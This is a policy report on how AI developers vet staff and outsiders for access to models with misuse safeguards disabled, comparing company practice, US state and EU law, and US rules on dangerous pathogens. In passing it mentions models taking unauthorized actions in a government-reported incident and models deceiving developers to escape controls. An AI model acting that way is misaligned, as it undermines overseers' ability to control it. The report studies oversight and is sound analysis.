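AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first to sign with both. Neither OpenAI nor AISI explains in its accounts of this work how individual testers are vetted. The developers presumably rely on each government to vet its own employees, much as Anthropic does with Claude Gov.

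AISI seems fairly free to publish what it finds. It told OpenAI about the July incident on August 3 and published its account the next day, including how many unauthorized actions each company's model took. One day's notice would have left OpenAI little time to negotiate over the text.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free usage, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels that limit what its own staff can see, from public information to information that only a closed internal group may see. These levels mainly guard against leaks, but METR says that limiting who knows what also reduces the risk from insiders.

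METR has had some of the best access of any outsider. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR (2026) says they had no editorial control and, except where the report notes otherwise, redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

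METR has also used its freedom to criticize Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about that risk. Its objections included the small sample and the wording of a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Outsiders like METR often have much less time than employees, even when they can use the same models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first gave two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit two days on site, then extended this to six days. The three had so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

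### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported.

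Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. The objection seems fair, since Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators, announced in October, include financial independence from the company.

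METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much closer to the pledge. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices, with desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, in general, the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The six are bound by contract and work in isolation from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects, who can't see what they are doing.

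These restrictions are stricter than those on Anthropic's own risk staff, at least in what the evaluators may see, but they have a clear purpose. This is also the only arrangement in which a developer has explicitly set outsiders' access by comparison with a particular group of its employees and then, apparently, provided that access.

METR is also one of the four organizations that OpenAI signed agreements with in November. The four have limited access to OpenAI's employees and none to its internal Slack, as critics of the program have complained. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team. A company has good reason to vet the people who read its training data, but this approval would also let OpenAI keep out a critic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of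 conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The terms differ a good deal between evaluators. The table's sources are Clubic and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* for Anthropic, and Mother Jones and Mowshowitz for OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
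| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk teams | No veto; redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may object to them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
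| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, safety tests and documents, for six weeks | Nothing public about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

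METR's work at OpenAI covers misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Ideally, METR wants evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. It seems to have come much closer to that at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

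Access to employees is also harder to guarantee than access to models. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, an evaluator can't learn much from employees who think they might be fired for talking.

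The public terms don't specify whether any embedded evaluator can use a model with its misuse safeguards off. METR's six embedded evaluators probably can, since their access matches that of Anthropic's risk teams and Anthropic uses helpful-only models to measure dangerous capabilities. The training checkpoints Apollo can access may include versions that refuse less than the finished model.

METR could also find out how Anthropic decides which employees get unrestricted models, because its remit includes the company's practices and Anthropic couldn't veto what METR published about them. OpenAI's evaluators are less likely to examine how OpenAI makes that decision. Mowshowitz points out that none of their assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

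### What an unaffiliated academic can get

The virologist from the earlier example works for a university, not for METR or a government institute. Her best way to get access to a frontier model without biology classifiers is still an exemption from Anthropic, because OpenAI's trusted access program covers only security work.

Companies have made ordinary access easier for people like her. Anthropic has initially offered 10,000 scientists free use of Claude, once it verifies the team's lead researcher. But this is a standard subscription, and presumably comes with the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its generally released models.

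She appears to have no access to pre-release models, unedited reasoning or helpful-only versions unless a company invites her. Developers choose their evaluators and often choose the same ones again. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR and Apollo among the outside bodies it worked with, and all four were still testing its models in 2026. Stan Ventures, summarizing OpenAI's policy from November 2025, says these evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and may receive funding or subsidized computing. OpenAI reviews their drafts for proprietary or risky information.

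Some of the difference is reasonable. A developer can check one organization properly and hold it to a contract, but checking thousands of academics individually would cost far more. METR also has years of experience handling confidential models. Still, a METR researcher gets access largely because METR hired her, and the virologist could be just as trustworthy and know far more about influenza.

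She could join an expert panel for one of the companies, or work with a group like SecureBio. Or she could download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Nobody would vet her, ask for a reason or read her prompts. The model would probably be weaker than the one METR is testing, but she wouldn't need a developer's permission to publish her findings.

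## What California, New York and the European Union require for staff access

So far, companies have written all the rules for staff themselves. California's law on internal use of the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's rules probably cover internal use in many cases. None of the three appears to require an employee to pass a test before using a model without misuse safeguards.

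The two state laws rely on disclosure. Companies must describe their plan for reducing risk and follow it, but "there is no minimum standard for this plan", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law lists ten topics for the framework, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Three of them concern what happens inside the company:

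- reviewing whether safeguards are adequate before the company releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally";
- cybersecurity practices that stop people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased model weights;
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight.

A company could cover the third topic with a few paragraphs on monitoring its coding agents. It would not have to explain who may use a helpful-only model, or whether anyone checks that person's background or reasons.

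California's SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, according to the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon qualifies, so the law could cover an engineer who used a helpful-only model to plan an attack with a pathogen. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the law probably wouldn't cover an engineer who directed the same model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. A company could therefore leave staff misuse of models for hacking out of its framework without obviously breaking the law.

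SB 53 doesn't require companies to vet outsiders either. Before a company deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so the virologist's exemption would count as deployment and the engineer's would not. But the law would let the company exempt the virologist without checking anything about her, so the strict checks that Anthropic and OpenAI apply to outsiders are their own choice.

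The law treats access for outside evaluators such as METR the same way as staff access, because it excludes access that a company gives a third party mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model. That wording probably also covers vendors' data labellers, since their ratings help to develop the model.

The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". California therefore imposes a justification test on the state employees who read about internal use, but not on the company employees who use the models internally.

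### New York's RAISE Act

In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that closely aligned New York's law with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws define catastrophic risk and deployment the same way, so New York's probably wouldn't cover staff who misuse a hacking model either.

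The most useful difference is how the two states word the framework duty. A California framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires one that "describes in detail how" the company "handles" it. A vague sentence about managing internal risk might satisfy California but not New York. A company that wants to report on a schedule other than every three months also needs New York's agreement, but only has to tell California which schedule it has chosen.

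A large developer has to file a disclosure statement before operating a model in New York and renew it every two years. The New York State Senate's text requires the statement to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. The state office that runs the scheme will therefore know which companies to question, but it won't necessarily learn from the statement which models they use internally or who has access to them.

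### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't specify whether this covers use inside the company.

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act usually covers models that a company uses internally, though their argument is indirect. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. Most internal models would count, because companies generally have to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before it is much use to staff.

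The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper don't think a company could rely on the second exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial model development. Helpful-only models seem harder to classify. An engineer who uses one to test a biology classifier might well be doing exempt testing, but a team that used one every day as a coding assistant would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

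The Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. It binds only the companies that sign it, and others have to show compliance some other way. It defines use to include the signatory's own use, and it requires signatories to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. This requirement is the closest that any of the three jurisdictions comes to a rule about staff. It obliges companies to act on insider threats, whereas the state laws' framework requirements oblige them only to describe what they do.

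Background checks on people who can access the weights would be an obvious way to comply. But the measure is one of the Code's security provisions, so a company could satisfy it without ever asking an engineer why he needed a helpful-only model.

The Code also lets signatories define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could use this freedom to classify its internal environment as lower risk and apply weaker safeguards there. A company that trusts its staff might do so in good faith.

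Signatories of the Code must describe to the European AI Office their security measures and how they use a model, including to build or evaluate other models. But according to Kwon and Casper, these detailed reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the office would mainly see the company's general framework, which the Code treats as a high-level description. A company might read Recital 97 more narrowly than Kwon and Casper do and so not send a detailed report on a model it never sells.

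### What a regulator could do about a double standard

A minimum standard might bar employees from using a helpful-only model without a background check, a written reason and an end date. A regulator could then check the company's records against that rule. If the law just requires a company to describe its practices, the regulator can only check whether the company follows its own description.

Suppose a company makes an outside virologist pass every check that Anthropic or OpenAI applies to outsiders, but lets any engineer turn off the biology classifier by asking his manager. If the company's published framework doesn't mention staff access, California's attorney general couldn't penalize it just for treating staff and outsiders differently. The attorney general could argue that the framework was inadequate because it didn't describe how the company manages risk from internal use. The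 company would probably reply that it had described its monitoring. New York's attorney general would have a better case, because New York requires a detailed description.

The position changes if the company has made a specific promise, such as OpenAI's promise to screen employees and contractors. If a company with such a rule in its legal framework let unscreened staff use its models, it would break its own framework, which is a violation in both states. It might also have made a false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

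Companies have a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a strict rule they have published for staff. A company can also withdraw a rule if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism might discourage that, but the state couldn't make the company keep the old rule.

The fines are small for companies this large. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalty provisions in both laws set fines but don't authorize either state's attorney general to order a company to remove an engineer's access.

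The regulator would also have to find out about a violation. Kwon and Casper point out that both states receive summaries, not the underlying evaluation data, and that neither law includes an independent way to verify the summaries. A product on the market draws complaints from users and tests by outside researchers, but internal use draws neither. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

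California bars companies from retaliating against whistleblowers who are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or is creating a catastrophic danger. Other staff have the state's general whistleblower protections. However, if the company's framework doesn't mention staff access, a loose policy may not break the law, so the employee would have to argue that it created a catastrophic danger. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

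Mandatory incident reports wouldn't help much either. Most critical safety incidents under SB 53 involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals model weights, except when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. Anthropic went eleven months without biological classifiers for contractors, including about three months after the law took effect. But the company found no harm, so it probably had no duty to report the gap as an incident.

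Anthropic's February Risk Report, which left those contractors out of its assessment, is a harder case. The law prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably apply, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have known about the gap. But a company that had checked its settings less carefully could make the same defense, unless a court found its ignorance unreasonable.

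### The reporting guide by Delaney and colleagues

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide because the laws leave companies so much discretion about what to report. The guide proposes a reporting standard that would suit all three jurisdictions and goes beyond the legal minimum. They say they ask for more than companies currently disclose, particularly about insider threats, because they consider the lack of reporting a safety gap.

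The guide covers internal use of unreleased models, and also of released models with reduced safety filters. It would cover a helpful-only version even if customers could already buy the ordinary version. The company would build a safety case addressing two dangers: a model that misbehaves, and an insider who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each danger, it would present evidence on three factors.

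**Means** is whether the insider could cause serious harm with the model's help. The company would test how much more the model helps people make weapons than publicly available models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorized staff. A helpful-only model would do badly on the second test because it is designed not to refuse. The authors expect that arguments based on a lack of means will weaken fastest as models improve.

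**Motive** is whether the insider wants to cause harm. Evidence would include background checks for high-risk roles, breaches of security rules by employees and contractors, and the number of people the company had flagged as a concern. The paper concedes that even excellent personnel security can't remove this risk, since foreign agents are hard to catch.

**Opportunity** is whether the insider could act without anyone stopping or noticing them. The company would report its criteria for each type of access, roughly how many people have each type, and how it logs and monitors their use. It would also report separately how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safety filters.

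Only some of this would help a regulator compare staff with outsiders. The table lists the four most useful indicators alongside what Anthropic or OpenAI has already made public about outsiders.

| Indicator for staff | Test it bears on | Public information about outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for access by role and type | Vetting, justification and scope | Both companies publish criteria for applicants |
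| Number of people with reduced-safeguard models | Scope | Anthropic: up to 10,000 at one company, and a few hundred others outside government |
| Background checks for high-risk roles | Vetting | OpenAI: ID check; Anthropic: review of the organization |
| Whether the company logs all use and looks for unusual patterns | Oversight | Anthropic: ongoing monitoring of exempt users |

The access criteria would be the most revealing, because a regulator could compare them with the form that outsiders fill in. The regulator could see, for example, if outsiders had to show an individual need while staff only had to belong to the research department. The number of staff with access would show how much that gap mattered, since a loose rule covering 20 people who build classifiers would be much less worrying than the same rule covering 2,000 people.

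A count is only as accurate as the company's knowledge of its own systems, though. Anthropic could have reported how many people it had approved for classifier-free access in early 2026 and missed about 50,000 contractors. A count of every account with the software setting for that access would have been more likely to include them.

The guide doesn't cover when each person's access expires, how many requests the company refused, or whether people had to give individual reasons. It calls for companies to compare internal models with public ones, but not the checks on staff with the checks on outside applicants, so the regulator would have to make that second comparison.

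### Why the authors want the insider section kept confidential

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies publish a summary of their reporting on misbehaving models but send the insider section to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of access criteria, monitoring and personnel vetting could show a malicious insider how to evade these controls. They compare this with penetration testing reports, which companies rarely publish for the same reason.

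This is a good argument for hiding how the monitoring works. An engineer who knew that the company reviewed only requests made through one tool could use another. The argument seems weaker for hiding how many people have helpful-only access, since that number wouldn't help him much. Anthropic has already published the size of its largest customer's exemption allowance. Companies could probably publish a rounded figure for staff, and say whether they require a written reason for access, without helping an attacker.

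If everything stays in the annex, customers and outside researchers can't tell whether staff face looser tests than they do. They would have to trust the regulator to notice, and the paper itself says reporting is only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess it. California and New York already exempt the summaries from public records requests, so a journalist couldn't use one to check.

### How the rules could change

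Kwon and Casper mostly set out options for closing the gaps in the law, with the drawbacks of each. One gap is that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so a company can decide when testing has turned into use that requires a review of its safeguards. Another is that companies judge which changes to a model are large enough to report, so an internal model could change a good deal through many small adjustments between summaries.

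One option is to base legal duties on what a system does and how the company runs it. Running a system with reduced safeguards could then trigger the duties, whether or not the company called the work research. This would cover helpful-only models directly, but regulators would still depend on companies to report these models honestly.

They also argue that internal use of a model should trigger the same safety requirements that developers already meet for comparable external products. They are writing about systems, not about vetting people, but if the principle were applied to misuse classifiers, the engineer's classifier would be on by default and he would need an exemption to turn it off, as the virologist does. The two cases would then differ mainly in how each exemption was approved.

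In Congress, two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. As Kwon and Casper read it, the ban on releasing a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody, so it wouldn't stop a company from giving its own staff an unsafe model.

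New York could act without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement it and consider further reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The department doesn't appear to have proposed any rules yet. It could plausibly require companies to report how many employees and contractors use models with reduced safeguards, and on what criteria. A rule that every such employee must pass a background check would have a weaker legal basis, because the law is about disclosure.

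SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power. The annual review that the state's Department of Technology must begin by January 1, 2027 covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to. California's legislature would have to pass another law to add a test for staff.

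## A comparison from biosecurity: access to dangerous pathogens in US laboratories

Federal law already requires individual staff to be vetted for access to dangerous pathogens. Since 2003 the Federal Select Agent Program has regulated who may handle the viruses, bacteria and toxins on a government list, which includes the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program together.

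An institution has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can hold a listed agent. Its application covers the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access, and the program inspects the site before approving the registration. According to the program's latest annual report, 230 institutions were registered at the end of 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

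### How a person gets approval

eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, the government's online copy of the rule, bars institutions from giving anyone access without federal approval of that individual.

Suppose the virologist wants to study the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, which was on the list at the end of 2024. Her university's responsible official, who answers to the government for the university's compliance, must first identify her as having a legitimate need for access. She then submits an FBI form and her fingerprints. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that would disqualify her, and the CDC approves or refuses her access. For agents that mainly threaten animals or plants, the Department of Agriculture decides.

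The program must refuse anyone the law calls a "restricted person". The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists these categories:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- people who are in the United States unlawfully;
- people "adjudicated as a mental defective", in the statute's dated wording, or committed to a mental institution;
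- nationals of countries that the US has designated as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents, and anyone acting for those governments;
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces;
- members of terrorist organizations and people acting for them.

The program may also refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorism-related crime or of being a foreign agent, and anyone else if public health requires it.

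Approval lasts three years at most, and then the FBI checks the person again. The government can cancel it earlier, and the institution can end someone's access when they no longer need it.

Under the rule, anyone able to gain possession of an agent has access to it, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if he never opens it. By that definition, all of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms had classifier-free access, including those who never asked about biology.

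### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a top category, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Tier 1 includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and smallpox. About half of the registered institutions hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

These institutions must assess a person's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. The eCFR text of the regulations requires a security plan that describes both procedures but leaves most of the content to the institution. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests checking a person's past addresses, jobs, education, criminal record and references, and perhaps holding an interview. For supervisors, it also suggests looking at past grievances and how well they have retained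 staff.

The suitability assessment can turn up things the FBI check would ignore. For example, several arrests without a conviction wouldn't make someone a restricted person, but an institution might see a worrying pattern in them. The institution is also supposed to weigh favorable information, such as good work since an old offense.

People with access must report problems that could affect their own or their colleagues' suitability. The Federal Select Agent Program also suggests annual performance evaluations and periodic reviews of whether a person's duties still require access. Institutions can let people step away for a while, for instance during a long illness, without having to tell the government.

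For Tier 1 agents, federal approval is only the first step. The Federal Select Agent Program recommends that a supervisor, or whoever knows the project best, justify a person's access, and that the responsible official make the final decision.

### Employees, visitors and cleaners

An institution's employees and its visiting researchers need the same federal approval, which includes an FBI check. If the virologist spends a month at another registered laboratory, she doesn't need a second check. Her university's official asks the government to share her approval with the host for a set period, and the host adds her to its own registration. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals, because some had access at more than one institution.

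The FBI also checks people who work in government laboratories, although it doesn't assess the laboratories as institutions. Staff at federal laboratories hold about 30% of all approvals, and staff at state and local ones hold about another 10%.

The FAQ also applies the same rule to cleaning and repair workers employed by the laboratory and those employed by contractors. They need approval or an approved escort, unless the laboratory moves the agents or adds more locks. The escort must be able to stop them from taking anything. The laboratory logs each visitor's name, escort, time of entry and purpose, and keeps the log for three years.

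Institutions may treat staff and visitors differently at the Tier 1 stage. An employer may already hold a technician's references and criminal record from when it hired him, and the guidance allows it to reuse them. It would have to collect the same information about the visiting virologist from scratch. The Federal Select Agent Program expects each institution to design its own suitability assessment, within employment and privacy laws that vary by state. The FBI check applies the same criteria to everyone, while the suitability assessment is closer to equivalent assurance, and each institution judges what is equivalent.

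Some people handle listed agents without approval. A hospital laboratory may learn that a patient's sample contains one only after testing it. In 2024, unregistered laboratories reported 190 incidents in which an agent might have escaped or exposed someone, and provided health services to 876 people as a result. As in the gap at Anthropic, nobody had decided that these people should have access. But a hospital that identifies the agent has to notify the government, whereas the setting on Anthropic's platforms also turned off the flags that might have alerted a reviewer.

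### The program on the four tests

The table separates the rules for all listed agents from the additions for Tier 1 agents. Several of these additions come from guidance, so institutions may meet the legal duty in other ways.

| Test | All listed agents | Added for Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | FBI records check on each person | Work, education and criminal history; references |
| Justification | The institution identifies a legitimate need and describes the work | A supervisor justifies access; the responsible official decides |
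| Scope | Registered agents, rooms and work; three years at most | Periodic review of whether duties still require access |
| Oversight | Entry logs; announced and unannounced inspections | Self-reporting, peer reporting and ongoing monitoring |

The program is probably strongest on vetting, because a government body makes the decision and the institution can't waive the vetting for a valued employee. OpenAI says it screens staff and contractors, but nobody outside the company has to approve a particular engineer's access to a model.

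Justification is weaker than it looks, because the FBI search doesn't consider whether the virologist needs the virus and the government relies largely on her university to judge that. A careless official there could presumably claim a legitimate need for everyone in a department. The government looks more closely at the research. In 2024 it approved 677 changes to registrations that added or modified a research objective. Certain experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug used against it, also need approval in advance.

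Three years is much longer than the six weeks the hypothetical engineer wanted without a biology classifier, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published any end date for access by its staff or outside users.

The program's inspections are frequent, with 196 in 2024, but oversight is limited in what it can reveal. An entry log would record that the virologist was in the room but not what she did there.

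### Refusals, delays and other costs

The government granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and barred 18 people as restricted, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used drugs unlawfully. One was under indictment, and one fell into the mental health category. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost.

The low number of refusals could mean that the check deters people with disqualifying records, that institutions screen them out earlier, or that most applicants don't need the check. The total doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. None of the 18 was barred for links to terrorism, the main danger the program exists to prevent.

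The annual report gives no waiting time for individuals. An institution can ask for a faster check if it shows good cause, such as a public health emergency or "a short term visit by a prominent researcher". This option suggests that the ordinary wait is sometimes long enough to disrupt work. An unknown postdoctoral researcher on a similar visit might wait longer, which would be a small double standard within the program.

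The worst delays for individuals may have come at the start. In 2003 the FBI could process about 1,200 applications a month, and researchers who had finished their paperwork risked missing a November deadline because their clearances hadn't arrived. *US amends select agent regs*, in The Scientist, reported that the government then allowed provisional access, so some people could keep working while the FBI finished checking them. An AI company that suddenly required clearance for all its researchers could face the same choice between stopping work and relaxing the rule.

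New institutions can wait years to register. Of the 12 applications pending when 2024 began, two dated from 2019. The government approved one of those during the year, and the other applicant withdrew. Four of the 12 were still under review at the end of the year. Applicants may cause some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory must fix any problems inspectors find before it can register.

The number of registered institutions has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew in the ten years to 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. A laboratory that withdrew because of the paperwork might give the same reason, so the figures can't show how much research the rules have discouraged.

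### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory in Maryland who was authorized to work with anthrax. He died in 2008 before he could be tried. In 2011 a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. That finding didn't clear him, and the FBI had also relied on other evidence.

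If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, his job gave him both the material and the skill to use it. After the attacks, Congress barred restricted persons from access to dangerous pathogens in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and a 2002 law led to the present program and its FBI checks. But Ivins still worked at the laboratory when those checks began, and presumably passed one. A search for convictions and immigration violations will rarely identify a respected researcher who intends harm.

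The Tier 1 rules of 2012 come closer to addressing this problem. They carried out an executive order from July 2010, a few months after the Justice Department closed the anthrax case. The Federal Select Agent Program's examples of insider threat include a person with legitimate access who misuses an agent after "a significant life changing event". Peer reporting could help in such a case, because a colleague may notice a change that no database records. But the colleague must be willing to report a friend, and a careful attacker might give no one a reason to report them.

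The case is a reason for AI developers not to treat an engineer's good background check as permanently valid. An employee who has had access to a helpful-only model for two years may have changed since the company hired him, and the company would have to look at his recent use or behavior to find out.

### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that pathogens are physical. Laboratories keep them in freezers in registered rooms, where an inspector can compare the vials with an inventory. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses, of which one was later recovered and the other eight appeared to be record-keeping problems. An inventory can still miss a theft, because bacteria multiply and a thief could grow a large supply from a sample too small to be noticed missing. But when an engineer asks a model a question, nothing goes missing that an inventory could show, and the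 engineer may need only to remember the answer.

In the whole United States, 8,902 people had approval to handle listed agents, while Anthropic allowed a single life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions. Checking 10,000 people would take more than twice as many approvals as the government granted in 2024. Thousands of a developer's own employees may also use a model every day for ordinary work, and checking each of them like a laboratory worker would make little sense if their classifiers stay on. A check limited to people with helpful-only models or classifier-free access might be manageable, but no company has published how many staff that would cover.

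No government body approves access to AI models person by person. Claude Gov's users come closest, because they hold government clearances, but the government vets them for classified work in general. A developer decides for itself which of its employees get access, like a laboratory that decides for itself who may handle dangerous pathogens. Extending the FBI check to AI would require a new law and an agreed list of dangerous models and settings, which would need revising far more often than a list of pathogens.

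AI developers have some advantages over laboratories in controlling access and monitoring use. A laboratory that ends someone's access has to collect keys, change locks and perhaps check its inventory, while a company can disable an account in seconds. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also record every request and answer, which is more complete than any laboratory log. A developer could therefore supervise its exempt staff more closely than the government supervises people who work with anthrax.

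## Should insiders be treated differently? The arguments tested

Arguments for giving staff lighter tests than outsiders are mostly based on a company's powers over its employees. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record everything an engineer asks, take back the engineer's laptop, question colleagues and dismiss the engineer. Supporters of a single standard mostly argue that the harm would be the same whoever asked the question.

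Few of the arguments are relevant to all four tests. For example, an employer's knowledge of its staff matters for vetting but has little to do with when anyone's access should end.

### What an employer knows about its staff

The developer knows far more about the engineer than about the virologist. It interviewed him and probably spoke to his references. He signed a contract that lets the company dismiss him, and his manager might notice if he became bitter or secretive. The developer knows the virologist only from a form and a review of her university. Asking the engineer to prove that he exists and works for a legitimate organization would tell the developer nothing new.

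But a job interview at an AI company presumably tests mainly whether the applicant can do the work. Several hours of questions about machine learning would reveal very little about whether he might help a terrorist group. The information also goes out of date. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, ideology and espionage for a foreign government among the reasons an insider might turn rogue, and any of these could develop years after the interview. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was a respected researcher.

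Checks the employer has already made should still count. If it searched the engineer's criminal record and work history last year, it could reasonably skip that step when he asks for an exemption. But if it only confirmed that he could write good code, it may know less about his trustworthiness than about the virologist's.

The engineer's contract is a weaker point in his favor than it seems, because the virologist also has a job to lose and her university also signs terms. Stix and colleagues point out that outside users must accept terms that forbid dangerous misuse, and recommend that employees commit to comparable rules for internal models. A general misconduct clause wouldn't tell the engineer whether he may ask a helpful-only model about anthrax out of curiosity.

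### Work that the developer can't see

The developer has no access to the places where outsiders work, so it can't tell whether a colleague has borrowed an outside virologist's account, who else is in her laboratory or what she does with the model's answers. This matters most in biology, because she has the equipment to act on those answers and the developer's own engineers probably don't.

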